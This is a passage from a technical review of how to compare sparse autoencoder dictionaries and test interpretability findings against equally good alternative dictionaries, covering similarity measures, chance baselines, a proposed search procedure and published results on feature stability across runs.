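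where both dictionaries have *n* features. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their directions.

Ignoring the sign is harmless only if feature strengths can be negative. In most SAEs they can't be, so a direction and its opposite respond to different inputs. Leaving out the absolute value avoids this problem.

Two features can also be compared by when they are active. Chanin does this with the F1 score, to compare SAE features with the known features of artificial data. For two dictionaries it is

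$$F_1 = \frac{2N_{\text{both}}}{N_1 + N_2}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of inputs that activate each feature and $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number that activate both. The score ignores both direction and strength. The correlation between the two features' strengths takes strength into account and is unaffected by rescaling. Both numbers depend on the text: features that agree on English web pages may not agree on French ones.

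For small groups of features, comparing the subspaces they span is sometimes more informative than comparing individual directions. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles. It doesn't change if the features rotate within their subspace, so it is suitable when the choice of basis is ambiguous. It is useless for comparing whole dictionaries, because each normally spans the entire space, which makes the overlap 1.

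| Measure | Harmless changes it ignores | Real differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best match above a threshold | order, length | splitting; smaller turns |
| PW-MCC | order, length, sign | reversed directions; changes to a few features |
| F1 of activity | order, length | different directions; different strengths |
| Subspace overlap | any change of basis within the subspace | different features in the same subspace |

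### A threshold that cannot fail

Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the dictionary has six directions 60 degrees apart, with one active at a time. Every activation is within 30 degrees of a direction, and the average unexplained share is

$$\frac{6}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/6} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{3\sqrt{3}}{4\pi} \approx 8.7\%$$

Turning all six directions by 30 degrees keeps the fit exactly as good and places each new feature between two old ones, as with the seven directions on a circle. But each new direction is only 30 degrees from two old ones, a cosine similarity of 0.87. With a threshold of 0.7, all six features count as shared and the comparison shows no difference.

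No other turn would have brought the score below 0.7, because a direction in this plane can be at most 30 degrees from the nearest old one. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.87, and a turn by a random angle scores 0.95 on average. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense in a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, but features for the days of the week may all lie near one plane.

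PW-MCC has the opposite weakness on the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, where rotating them by 60 degrees gives the original directions with their signs reversed.

| Measure | Six directions turned by 30° | Three directions turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Average best-match cosine | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Share of features matched at 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| PW-MCC | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| F1 with the best match | 0.50 | 0.50 |
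| Subspace overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three-direction dictionaries are identical by PW-MCC, although their paired features are never active on the same input. Only F1 shows a substantial difference in both cases, and it would miss other differences. The most relevant measure is agreement in activity for a finding about when a feature is active, and the signed cosine for a finding about the effect of removing a direction.

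### What chance alone produces

These scores need a chance level, as the Rand index for clusterings does. For 3,072 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.13, so 0.7 is far above chance there, but not in small spaces. Song and colleagues tested their score on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features and a standard SAE scored 0.63. By a rough estimate, two unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.6.

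The overlap expected by chance between random subspaces of dimensions *p* and *q* in a space of *m* dimensions is max(*p*, *q*)/*m*. Delisle and Tan compared groups of features related to the dominant direction across training runs and found an overlap of 0.68 in GPT-2 and 0.27 in Pythia-6.9B. Chance alone would give 0.59 in GPT-2, where the groups span 455 of 768 dimensions, and 0.03 in Pythia-6.9B. Applying the correction used in the adjusted Rand index gives 0.22 for GPT-2 and 0.25 for Pythia-6.9B, so the GPT-2 groups are no more alike than the Pythia-6.9B groups once chance is taken into account.

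Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of inputs have an F1 of 0.01 on average. They agree on 98% of inputs, so plain agreement is a bad measure for sparse features. Choosing the best match among thousands of candidates raises the F1 expected by chance, which researchers can estimate by shuffling the inputs for one dictionary and matching again.

Random directions spread evenly through the space can be too easy a baseline to beat, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Korznikov and colleagues offer a stricter baseline, drawing random directions that follow the variance of the activations. The dominant direction has to be removed first. In GPT-2 it holds 97% of the variance, so if it were left in, most pairs of directions drawn this way would pass a threshold of 0.7, ignoring sign.

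The scale runs from the chance level to the similarity between two ordinary training runs that differ only in their random start. If a dictionary is at least as similar to the first one as such a rerun would be, it may still count against a finding, but it isn't the very different alternative the search was meant to produce.

### What to fix before the search starts

If researchers choose these standards after seeing the results, they can usually get the answer they want. They should write down in advance:

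- the layer, the text and any excluded token positions, and whether to remove a dominant direction
- the dictionary size and L0 that every alternative must match
- the quality measures and the tolerance for each, both overall and on the inputs that the finding concerns
- the number of repeated measurements, so that the margin of error fits inside the tolerance
- the features that must differ, and the measure of difference that suits the finding, with or without the sign
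- the chance level, the level for ordinary reruns, and the score below which a dictionary counts as different

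## Producing the alternatives

Once the standards are written down, a researcher needs candidate dictionaries to compare with the first one. The easiest way to get one is to retrain with a new random seed, but this does nothing to make the candidate differ from the first. Listing every possible alternative would settle the question, but is feasible only for tiny networks or a handful of features. Between these two options, researchers can change the form of the dictionary or search directly for dictionaries that differ from the first.

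### New random seeds

Retraining the same SAE from a different random start gives a candidate with the same size, L0 and sparsity rule, so the comparison is automatically fair. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE, so twenty candidates would take ten GPU-days. Statisticians would normally also resample the training data for each run. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies only the initial weights, on the grounds that resampling datasets of millions or billions of activations would need too much memory and storage.

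Random restarts can fail to produce alternatives because training may favour one solution every time. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) shows this with tiny colour images. In one class of images, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore sort the images perfectly by either rule, but across random restarts it consistently learned the one about corners. Anyone relying on restarts alone would have wrongly concluded that no other rule worked.

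Even when training can reach an alternative, finding it may take many runs. If one run in twenty reaches it, there is a 36% chance that twenty runs will all miss it. Reducing that risk below 5% takes 59 runs, or about 30 GPU-days.

### Other sizes, sparsity rules and data

Changing the sparsity rule can show which constraint a finding depends on. Shi and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty rewards smaller feature strengths even when the same features stay active. TopK removes that pressure but gives every token the same number of active features, however much there is to describe. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. If a finding holds with the L1 penalty but fails with both TopK and BatchTopK at the same L0, the penalty probably produced it.

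Theory gives a reason to try dictionaries of several sizes, although a dictionary of a different size no longer meets the matching standard. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* out of *M* directions, and that all combinations of *K* features occur with sufficiently varied strengths. They also assume that no combination of up to 2*K* directions nearly cancels out, in the original dictionary or in any rival. They prove that no rival of any size can fit the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active features, and that any smaller rival needs at least 2*K* on some inputs. They illustrate this with a vocabulary that merges "tree" and "sidewalk" into one word, so that describing a tree alone takes the merged word plus another for the missing sidewalk.

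Real dictionaries fit only approximately, but Peng and colleagues prove that a small dictionary with the right sparsity should still recover the most common true features. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE, up to a size of 131,072. SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

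Peng and colleagues take this as support for a fixed set of underlying features. However, SAEs of every size are trained to be sparse, so a feature that exists only because of that constraint could also persist across sizes. The paper also reports broad features that disappear at medium sizes and return at larger ones. Checking against only one larger dictionary can therefore make a broad feature look less robust than it is.

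### A different kind of decomposition

K-means clusters, local factor analysers and principal components don't share the constraints of an SAE, so they can expose an error that all SAEs have in common. The network's own neurons can too, and they need no training. The finding has to be restated as a procedure that works in any of these decompositions, such as "score every unit by its mean strength on French minus its mean strength on other languages, then remove the top-scoring unit".

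Alternatives that meet the quality standard are hard to produce. K-means has one active unit per token and principal components have nearly all units active, so neither can match an SAE's L0. Principal components also depend heavily on the data. When Peng and colleagues compared components from different text collections, most comparisons found no matches, and none found more than 15%. A finding that fails in one such basis might fail in another for unrelated reasons.

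Another way to produce an alternative is to remove the information the first model used and train again. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) does this for classifiers by projecting the inputs away from the directions the first classifier relied on. The second classifier differed from the first more than an independently retrained one did. The method works for classifiers because different information can predict the same label, but it fails for dictionaries because an alternative dictionary has to capture the same information as the first.

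### A precedent in feature selection

Feature selection means choosing a few columns of a data table from which to predict a label. Bach (2023), in *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection*, looks for a second set of columns that is also good but sufficiently different. He lists four ways to combine the two goals:

- optimise quality and difference together, as two objectives
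- optimise quality and require a minimum difference
- optimise difference and require a minimum quality
- require a minimum of each and accept any solution

Bach chooses to optimise quality under a required difference, because users then don't have to specify an acceptable quality in advance. He measures the difference between two sets *F* and *F*′ by

$$1 - \frac{2\,|F \cap F'|}{|F| + |F'|}$$

How much two sets of equal size differ can be measured by the share of columns in one that are missing from the other. Suppose the task is to choose three of six columns, *a* to *f*, with quality scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1, and the quality of a set is the sum of its scores.

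| Columns it may share with the best set | Best choice | Quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 24 | none |
| 2 | *a*, *b*, *d* | 23 | 4% |
| 1 | *a*, *d*, *e* | 18 | 25% |
| 0 | *d*, *e*, *f* | 10 | 58% |

With a quality tolerance of 5%, the only alternative replaces *c* with *d*. Any claim that depends on *a* and *b* still holds, but a claim that *c* is necessary is false.

Each column is either included or excluded, so the difference requirement becomes a set of linear constraints. For suitable quality measures, an integer-programming solver can then find the best alternative or prove that none exists. The problem is NP-hard even when quality is a simple sum. In Bach's tests on 30 datasets with five selection methods, requiring more alternatives or greater difference tended to lower quality, and strict settings sometimes left no valid solution. Searching for alternatives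 one after another was much faster than searching for all of them at once, and gave similar quality.

He also found that the selection methods' quality scores were sometimes only weakly related to how well the columns predicted the label, so an alternative that scored poorly could still predict well. This is another reason to judge a dictionary by its effect on the network's predictions as well as by its reconstruction error.

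A dictionary search can't provide the same proof that no alternative exists, because its directions vary continuously instead of coming from a fixed list, and training finds local optima at best.

### An explicit search for dictionaries

No published study appears to have run a search of this kind on the features of a neural network, so the procedure here is a proposal. For testing a finding, it makes sense to optimise difference under a required quality, since the researcher has already fixed the tolerance. Let *D* be the first dictionary, *T* the set of its features that the finding concerns, *L* the loss and τ the quality tolerance. The problem is to find a dictionary *D*′ of the same size that solves

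$$\min_{D'} \; S(D', D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(D') \leq L(D) + \tau, \quad L_0(D') = L_0(D)$$

$$\text{where} \quad S(D', D) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max_l \; d_j^\top d'_l$$

*S* is the average similarity between the features in *T* and their closest matches in the new dictionary. A TopK encoder sets L0 by design, which leaves only the loss to control. The simplest way to do so is to add the similarity to the training loss as a penalty:

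$$\min_{D'} \; L(D') + \beta\, S(D', D)$$

The weight β doesn't guarantee any particular loss, so the researcher has to try several values:

1. Train with β = 0, which is an ordinary rerun and shows how much difference arises without any pressure.
2. Train again with larger and larger values of β, measuring *L* and *S* each time on activations kept out of training.
3. Among the dictionaries within the tolerance, both overall and on the inputs that the finding concerns, keep the one with the lowest *S*.
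4. Set β back to zero and continue training that dictionary, to see whether its directions return to the old ones.
5. Repeat from several random starts, and also from *D* itself, since a search that starts there can follow any directions in which the loss is flat.

Hossain and colleagues solved a related problem for clusterings with an augmented Lagrangian method, which handles constraints by adjusting the penalties for breaking them. They made dissimilarity the objective and relied on assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre for quality, so their method did not guarantee that quality stayed within a stated tolerance. For dictionaries, the same kind of solver could enforce the limit on *L*, which would remove the need to choose β.

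A plain similarity penalty keeps pushing on features that are already different, which wastes quality. *MetaSAEs* (2026) contains a useful template. It trains a small second SAE on the directions of the first and penalises each direction $d_i$ that the second SAE can rebuild well:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is meant to discourage features that are combinations of other features, but the formula also works if the nearest direction in a rival dictionary replaces the reconstruction $\hat d_i$. For directions of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*, the squared distance is 2 − 2*c*. With σ² = 0.2, the penalty is 1 for identical directions, 0.37 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.7, so it has little effect once the directions clearly differ.

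Restricting the search to the features in *T* also saves a lot of computation. At the sizes Korznikov and colleagues used (73,728 features, 2,304 dimensions and about 4,100 activations per training step), comparing all pairs of features would take about nine times as many multiplications as running the SAE. Comparing ten old features with the whole new dictionary would add only about 0.1% to the SAE's multiplications. Training with six values of β, each from three random starts, would then take about nine GPU-days.

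This search compares only directions, so it will miss the alternatives that Nelson and colleagues describe, in which different sets of feature strengths are equally accurate for the same dictionary. If the claim is about when a feature is active, *S* should therefore measure how closely features agree in when they are active. The researcher can also freeze *D* and train only a second encoder, rewarding it for activating different features from the first.

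### What difference might cost

In the closest published experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a nearly random SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Like Bach, they made quality the objective and difference a constraint, but their constraint keeps each direction close to a random starting point instead of pushing it away from a particular rival.

The two constraints are related, because a new direction that stays close to its random starting point also stays away from the old dictionary's directions. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction from an unrelated old dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the nearest of 73,728 random starting points, which is an angle of 85 degrees. A new direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can move at most 37 degrees, so it stays at least 48 degrees away from the old direction. The table repeats this calculation for the tighter limits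 that Korznikov and colleagues also tried.

| Required similarity to random start | Highest possible match with a typical unrelated feature | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.852 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 |

So a dictionary can fall below the usual threshold of 0.7 on nearly every feature of another, unrelated dictionary while losing 6.7 percentage points of explained variance. A search that has to avoid only one dictionary has far more freedom and should lose less. Nobody knows whether it could reduce the loss to half a point, roughly the tolerance suggested above.

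### Cheap ways to look different

An optimiser lowers the similarity score in whatever way costs least, and some of the cheapest ways are uninformative.

The search can split a feature into two directions that lean to opposite sides of the old one, like the pairs built around a dominant direction. At 46 degrees from the old direction, each has a similarity of only 0.69 with it. The split uses one more active feature, so the search has to use one fewer elsewhere. To detect a split, the researcher can try to rebuild each missing direction from its best three replacements. The split pair rebuilds it perfectly, whereas three unrelated directions in a space of this size reach a similarity of only about 0.16. The researcher can also check which inputs activate the new features. The two halves of a split are active on the same inputs as the old feature. If the search has instead divided the feature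 by topic, the parts are active on separate inputs that together cover the old ones.

The search can also turn a direction just far enough to pass the threshold. If 2% of the tokens are French and the French feature is one of 64 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features active on them, turning it by 46 degrees lowers reconstruction by only 0.016 percentage points overall. On French text it lowers reconstruction by 0.8 points, so a separate tolerance of half a point for French text would rule out this change.

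Many similarity scores just below the threshold are a sign of this trick, so researchers should report the full distribution of scores. The result may also mix the old solution with a new one. When Ross and colleagues gradually strengthened their penalty, the network used both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths. Continuing to train without the penalty helps to distinguish the cases. If the directions move back, they were not at an optimum and the penalty was holding them in place. Directions that stay put are either at another optimum or in a region where the loss is flat.

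If the score covers the whole dictionary, the search can also exploit rarely active features, because changing them barely affects the fit. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features with 64 active per token, and half of the features are each active on one token in 100,000. Together, those rare features account for about 0.26% of the squared feature strengths. The search could replace them all within a tolerance of half a percentage point, and the average similarity would fall from 1 to about 0.55. Weighting each feature by its share of the squared strengths reveals this, because the weighted average would still be above 0.99.

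When the score compares encoders, an SAE can also be made to look different without changing any feature strength, by adding components to its encoder weights along directions in which the activations don't vary. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) describe the same problem for image classifiers in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They train several classifiers at once and penalise them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input. Classifiers can satisfy such a penalty by differing only in directions in which natural images never vary, while making identical predictions on every real image.

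Teney and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each model's sensitivities close to the directions in which natural images vary. They first tried enforcing this with a strict projection, but that made the models too hard to train. For an SAE, comparing the encoders only along the leading principal components of the activations may be enough.

### Testing the search on known answers

A search that finds no alternative is informative only if it would have found one that existed. Ross and colleagues could check this with their coloured images because they knew exactly two rules worked. After the first network learned the rule about corners, they trained a second with a penalty on sensitivity to the pixels the first had used, and it learned the rule about the top row. A third network, penalized for sensitivity to both sets of pixels, did no better than guessing.

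One paper concluded that the search has covered all the possible models once accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes the same procedure but says only that the search "may have" covered them all. That caution is appropriate for dictionaries, since a very strong penalty can ruin a model even when a good alternative exists.

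A comparable test for dictionaries needs synthetic activations with one part that allows a single dictionary and another that allows many. One possible design uses 66 dimensions and exactly two active features per input:

- **Unique part:** half of the inputs are sums of two out of 128 random directions in the first 64 dimensions, with varied positive strengths and all pairs represented.
- **Ambiguous part:** the other half are points spread evenly around a circle in the remaining two dimensions. As in the earlier circle example, three directions 120 degrees apart fit these points exactly at any angle.

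The two parts must appear on separate inputs. If every input contained both parts and had four active features, each of the 128 directions could gain a component in the plane of the circle, and the three circle features could cancel it without any extra active features. The supposedly unique part would then be ambiguous too.

A dictionary of 131 features fits all these inputs perfectly, and the outcome of the search shows whether it works:

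| Similarity, 128 random directions | Similarity, three circle directions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| stays near 1 | falls to about 0.5 | the search works |
| stays near 1 | stays near 1 | the search is too weak |
| falls | falls | the tolerance is too loose, or the search is exploiting a loophole |

Even a working search will find a few alternatives in the unique part, because the tolerance allows some error. Each of the 128 features accounts for 1/256 of the total squared length, so turning one by 46 degrees adds about 0.2 percentage points of error. A tolerance of half a point allows two such turns, and finding many more would indicate a fault in the search.

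The first dictionary must also have found the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 equally frequent features, with 20 active on average. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. A search that started from the BatchTopK dictionary could find an alternative in the unique part, and this result would be correct because the alternative would be the true dictionary.

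Later versions of the test could add noise, unequal frequencies and other kinds of ambiguity, such as two features that always occur together. Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate such features. Success on synthetic data may still not carry over to a real network. TopK's advantage in this experiment disappeared on real activations, where its nearly random version was again competitive with the normal one.

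### Listing every explanation

For very small networks, researchers can list all the candidates and test each one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for explanations of whole computations, not for dictionaries. It defines an explanation as an algorithm together with a mapping from each of its steps to a place in the network. It calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

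Researchers have tested two common strategies for explaining a network's behaviour. *Where-then-what* first finds a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interprets the neurons in it. *What-then-where* starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that represent its variables. To check a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace the relevant neurons' values with those from a run on another input, and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap. A perfect score means that the two agree for every pair of inputs.

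Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has 18 connections, and so at most 262,144 subsets of connections. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, which gave 535.8 readings per circuit on average and 45,543 in all. For what-then-where, they tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings left after discarding those contained in larger ones.

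The raw counts probably overstate the real disagreement, as the details of another XOR network in the paper show. Of 56 candidate formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings, including these two:

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

Some explanations are the same computation with true and false exchanged at both intermediate steps, and their mappings use the same neurons. Others differ only in states that never occur. In one circuit with 24 readings, the output neuron can be read both as "not the first input" and as "the second input and not the first". These gates disagree only when both inputs to the neuron are false, which never happens in that reading. Forcing the network into that state might distinguish them, but the criterion for consistent readings doesn't require it. A more substantial ambiguity in the same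 network is that either of two neurons can serve as the step *A* ∨ *B*, so the location of that step is not unique.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. To keep the search manageable, Méloux and colleagues considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network, so the true numbers for where-then-what are higher.

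Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

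It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. A network with hidden layers of five neurons already has about a trillion subsets of connections, so listing them all for a language model is infeasible. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they examined only its last few layers, which they had made three neurons wide. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

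Language models are much larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform many tasks at once, which may reduce it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Their counts don't give the number of alternative dictionaries, because a dictionary has to reconstruct every activation from a few active features, while a circuit only has to reproduce the output.

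For a small group of features, we may still be able to map every alternative. Chemists face the same problem when they separate a mixture into components, each with a non-negative concentration over time and a non-negative spectrum. Given one solution, they can multiply the concentrations by an invertible matrix *T* and the spectra by its inverse, and the result fits the data equally well. *Exploring the effects of Lx-norm penalty terms in multivariate curve resolution methods* (2019) maps all the matrices *T* that keep everything non-negative, for mixtures of two or three components. With *p* components, *T* has *p*(*p* − 1) free entries once scale is fixed. Two components give 2 free entries and three give 6, but ten give 90, which is too many for an exhaustive grid.

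For two features, the range of alternatives is easy to map. In the earlier toy example, every activation combines French (at 0 degrees) and question (at 90 degrees), each with a strength between 1 and 2, so the activations lie at angles between 26.6 and 63.4 degrees. Two directions less than 180 degrees apart can reconstruct all of these activations with non-negative strengths if and only if one direction is at 26.6 degrees or below and the other is at 63.4 degrees or above. The French direction is therefore far from determined. A single input that contains French but no question would narrow its range to 0 degrees or below, and requiring that input to have only one active feature would fix the direction at exactly 0.

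## What repeated training and rival sparse autoencoders have shown

Most published studies of this question retrain the same SAE from a new random start, or train another type of SAE on the same activations, and then count how many features match. They do not search for the most different dictionary that fits equally well, so they give only a lower bound on how much equally good dictionaries can disagree. When two equally good runs disagree about a feature, an alternative clearly exists, but a deliberate search might also find alternatives to features on which the runs agree.

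### Two runs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one, first by their encoder weights and then by their dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

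Some of the features without a partner were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no partner in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, so some features may stay unmatched no matter how many SAEs are trained.

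Song and colleagues report a higher figure, a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, and argue that suitable choices make high consistency attainable. Part of the gap arises because their figure is a PW-MCC, an average similarity after matching, whereas 30% and 42% are shares of features above a cutoff. If 42% of features matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.3, the average would be 0.57, which is higher than 0.42 but still well below 0.80.

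The settings probably account for much of the remaining difference. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, tried six values of *k*, and kept the one with the highest agreement between runs, which was 0.82 at *k* = 20, the smallest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries and fewer active features both increase the overlap. They also required the encoders to match, which Song and colleagues did not. Song and colleagues used only 500 million training tokens, which would tend to lower their score, since longer training usually increases agreement.

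Agreement can be much lower than either figure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied nearly the same rule as Paulo and Belrose to TopK SAEs on the smaller Pythia-70M, and fewer than 2% of features counted as shared. The percentage of shared features therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the network.

Synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, where the true features were known, support choosing *k* for high agreement between runs. Recovery of the true features was best when *k* equalled the true number of active features, and agreement generally rose and fell with recovery. But when a dictionary had 160 features for only 80 true ones, it matched the true features at 0.95, while separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. The surplus features gave each run several good ways to represent the same thing. Low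 agreement can therefore result from surplus features, even when the dictionary contains every true feature.

Song and colleagues also show that the most frequent features tend to return more closely than the rarest. In their Pythia SAEs, the rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Matched features with similar directions usually had similar descriptions too. A language model that compared the descriptions gave an average score of 8.3 out of 10 to pairs with a similarity above 0.58, and 1.7 to pairs below about 0.11.

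### The reappearance rate

Two runs can show only whether a feature returned once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order. With one SAE as the reference, the reappearance rate of its feature *i* is the share of the other 95 that contain a close match:

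$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j\; d_i^\top d_j^{(s)} \geq 0.7\right]$$

Here $d_j^{(s)}$ is direction *j* in SAE *s*, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The mean rate was about 0.75, so on average, a feature had a match in about three quarters of the other runs.

Features varied widely around the mean. About 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setting, so the exact shares are uncertain.) Sampling noise doesn't explain this variation, because if every feature had a true rate of 0.75, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of only 0.044 and hardly any feature would land in either group.

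Stable and unstable features respond to different kinds of text. Typical unstable features were active on words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran", and typical stable ones on reflexive pronouns or phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

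Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by setting the strengths of *N* randomly chosen stable features to zero and, separately, those of 4*N* unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features). Removing the stable features did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

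This result is only partly reassuring. Weak or rare features can change direction with almost no effect on the reconstruction, so we should expect them to vary most. The test also matched the groups by how often their features are active but not by how strongly, and stable features reach higher strengths. Finally, the test averages over random groups of features, so a small average effect for unstable features doesn't help someone whose finding rests on one of them.

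The reappearance rate detects a failure that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the sparse autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still received high interpretability scores, as in the study by Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds.

### A shared region with different directions

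When a feature does not reappear in a second dictionary, that dictionary may have lost the information, or it may describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the latter is common.

Their clearest evidence is a simple classifier that predicts from a feature's direction alone whether the feature is unstable. It reached an F1 score of up to about 0.73, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. It scored nearly as well on features from a different run as on features from the run it was trained on. So unstable features occupy much the same region of the space in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

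They also measured how many dimensions each group fills. Unstable features had an effective rank (a count of dimensions that gives less weight to the minor ones) of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, against about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also captured the unstable features of another run nearly as well as they captured their own. However, a subspace of this size still has 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with two for the planes in the earlier examples. It would contain about 60% of any random direction's squared length by chance, so much of the overlap is unsurprising.

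One experiment tested whether such a region could cause the instability, using artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. Nearly every run recovered the eighty features outside the plane. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25, although the runs agreed much better than chance on the subspace those features occupied.

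Basis ambiguity can't fully explain the instability, even in this example. If each run had placed twenty features at new angles within the plane, nearly every one would have been within 46 degrees of a feature in any other run, close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. A rate of 0.25 means that most of the learned features must point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their model shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable feature in a language model arises that way.

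A further test on the same data suggests that information about the true directions was still there. The researchers took activations with exactly one active unstable feature, added that feature's direction to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results with k-means. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the SAE's own features were. But when the researchers put these centres into the dictionary and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve, so the training objective did not reward finding the better directions.

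### How the type of SAE changes the result

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same layer with other SAEs of the same size. HierarchicalTopK, the only new design among them, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct activations well at several values of *k*.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
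| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable, but they explain too little variance and would fail any reasonable quality tolerance. At an L0 of about 60, they explain almost six percentage points less variance than TopK SAEs, and with about 50% more active features, the ReLU SAE is still more than three points behind.

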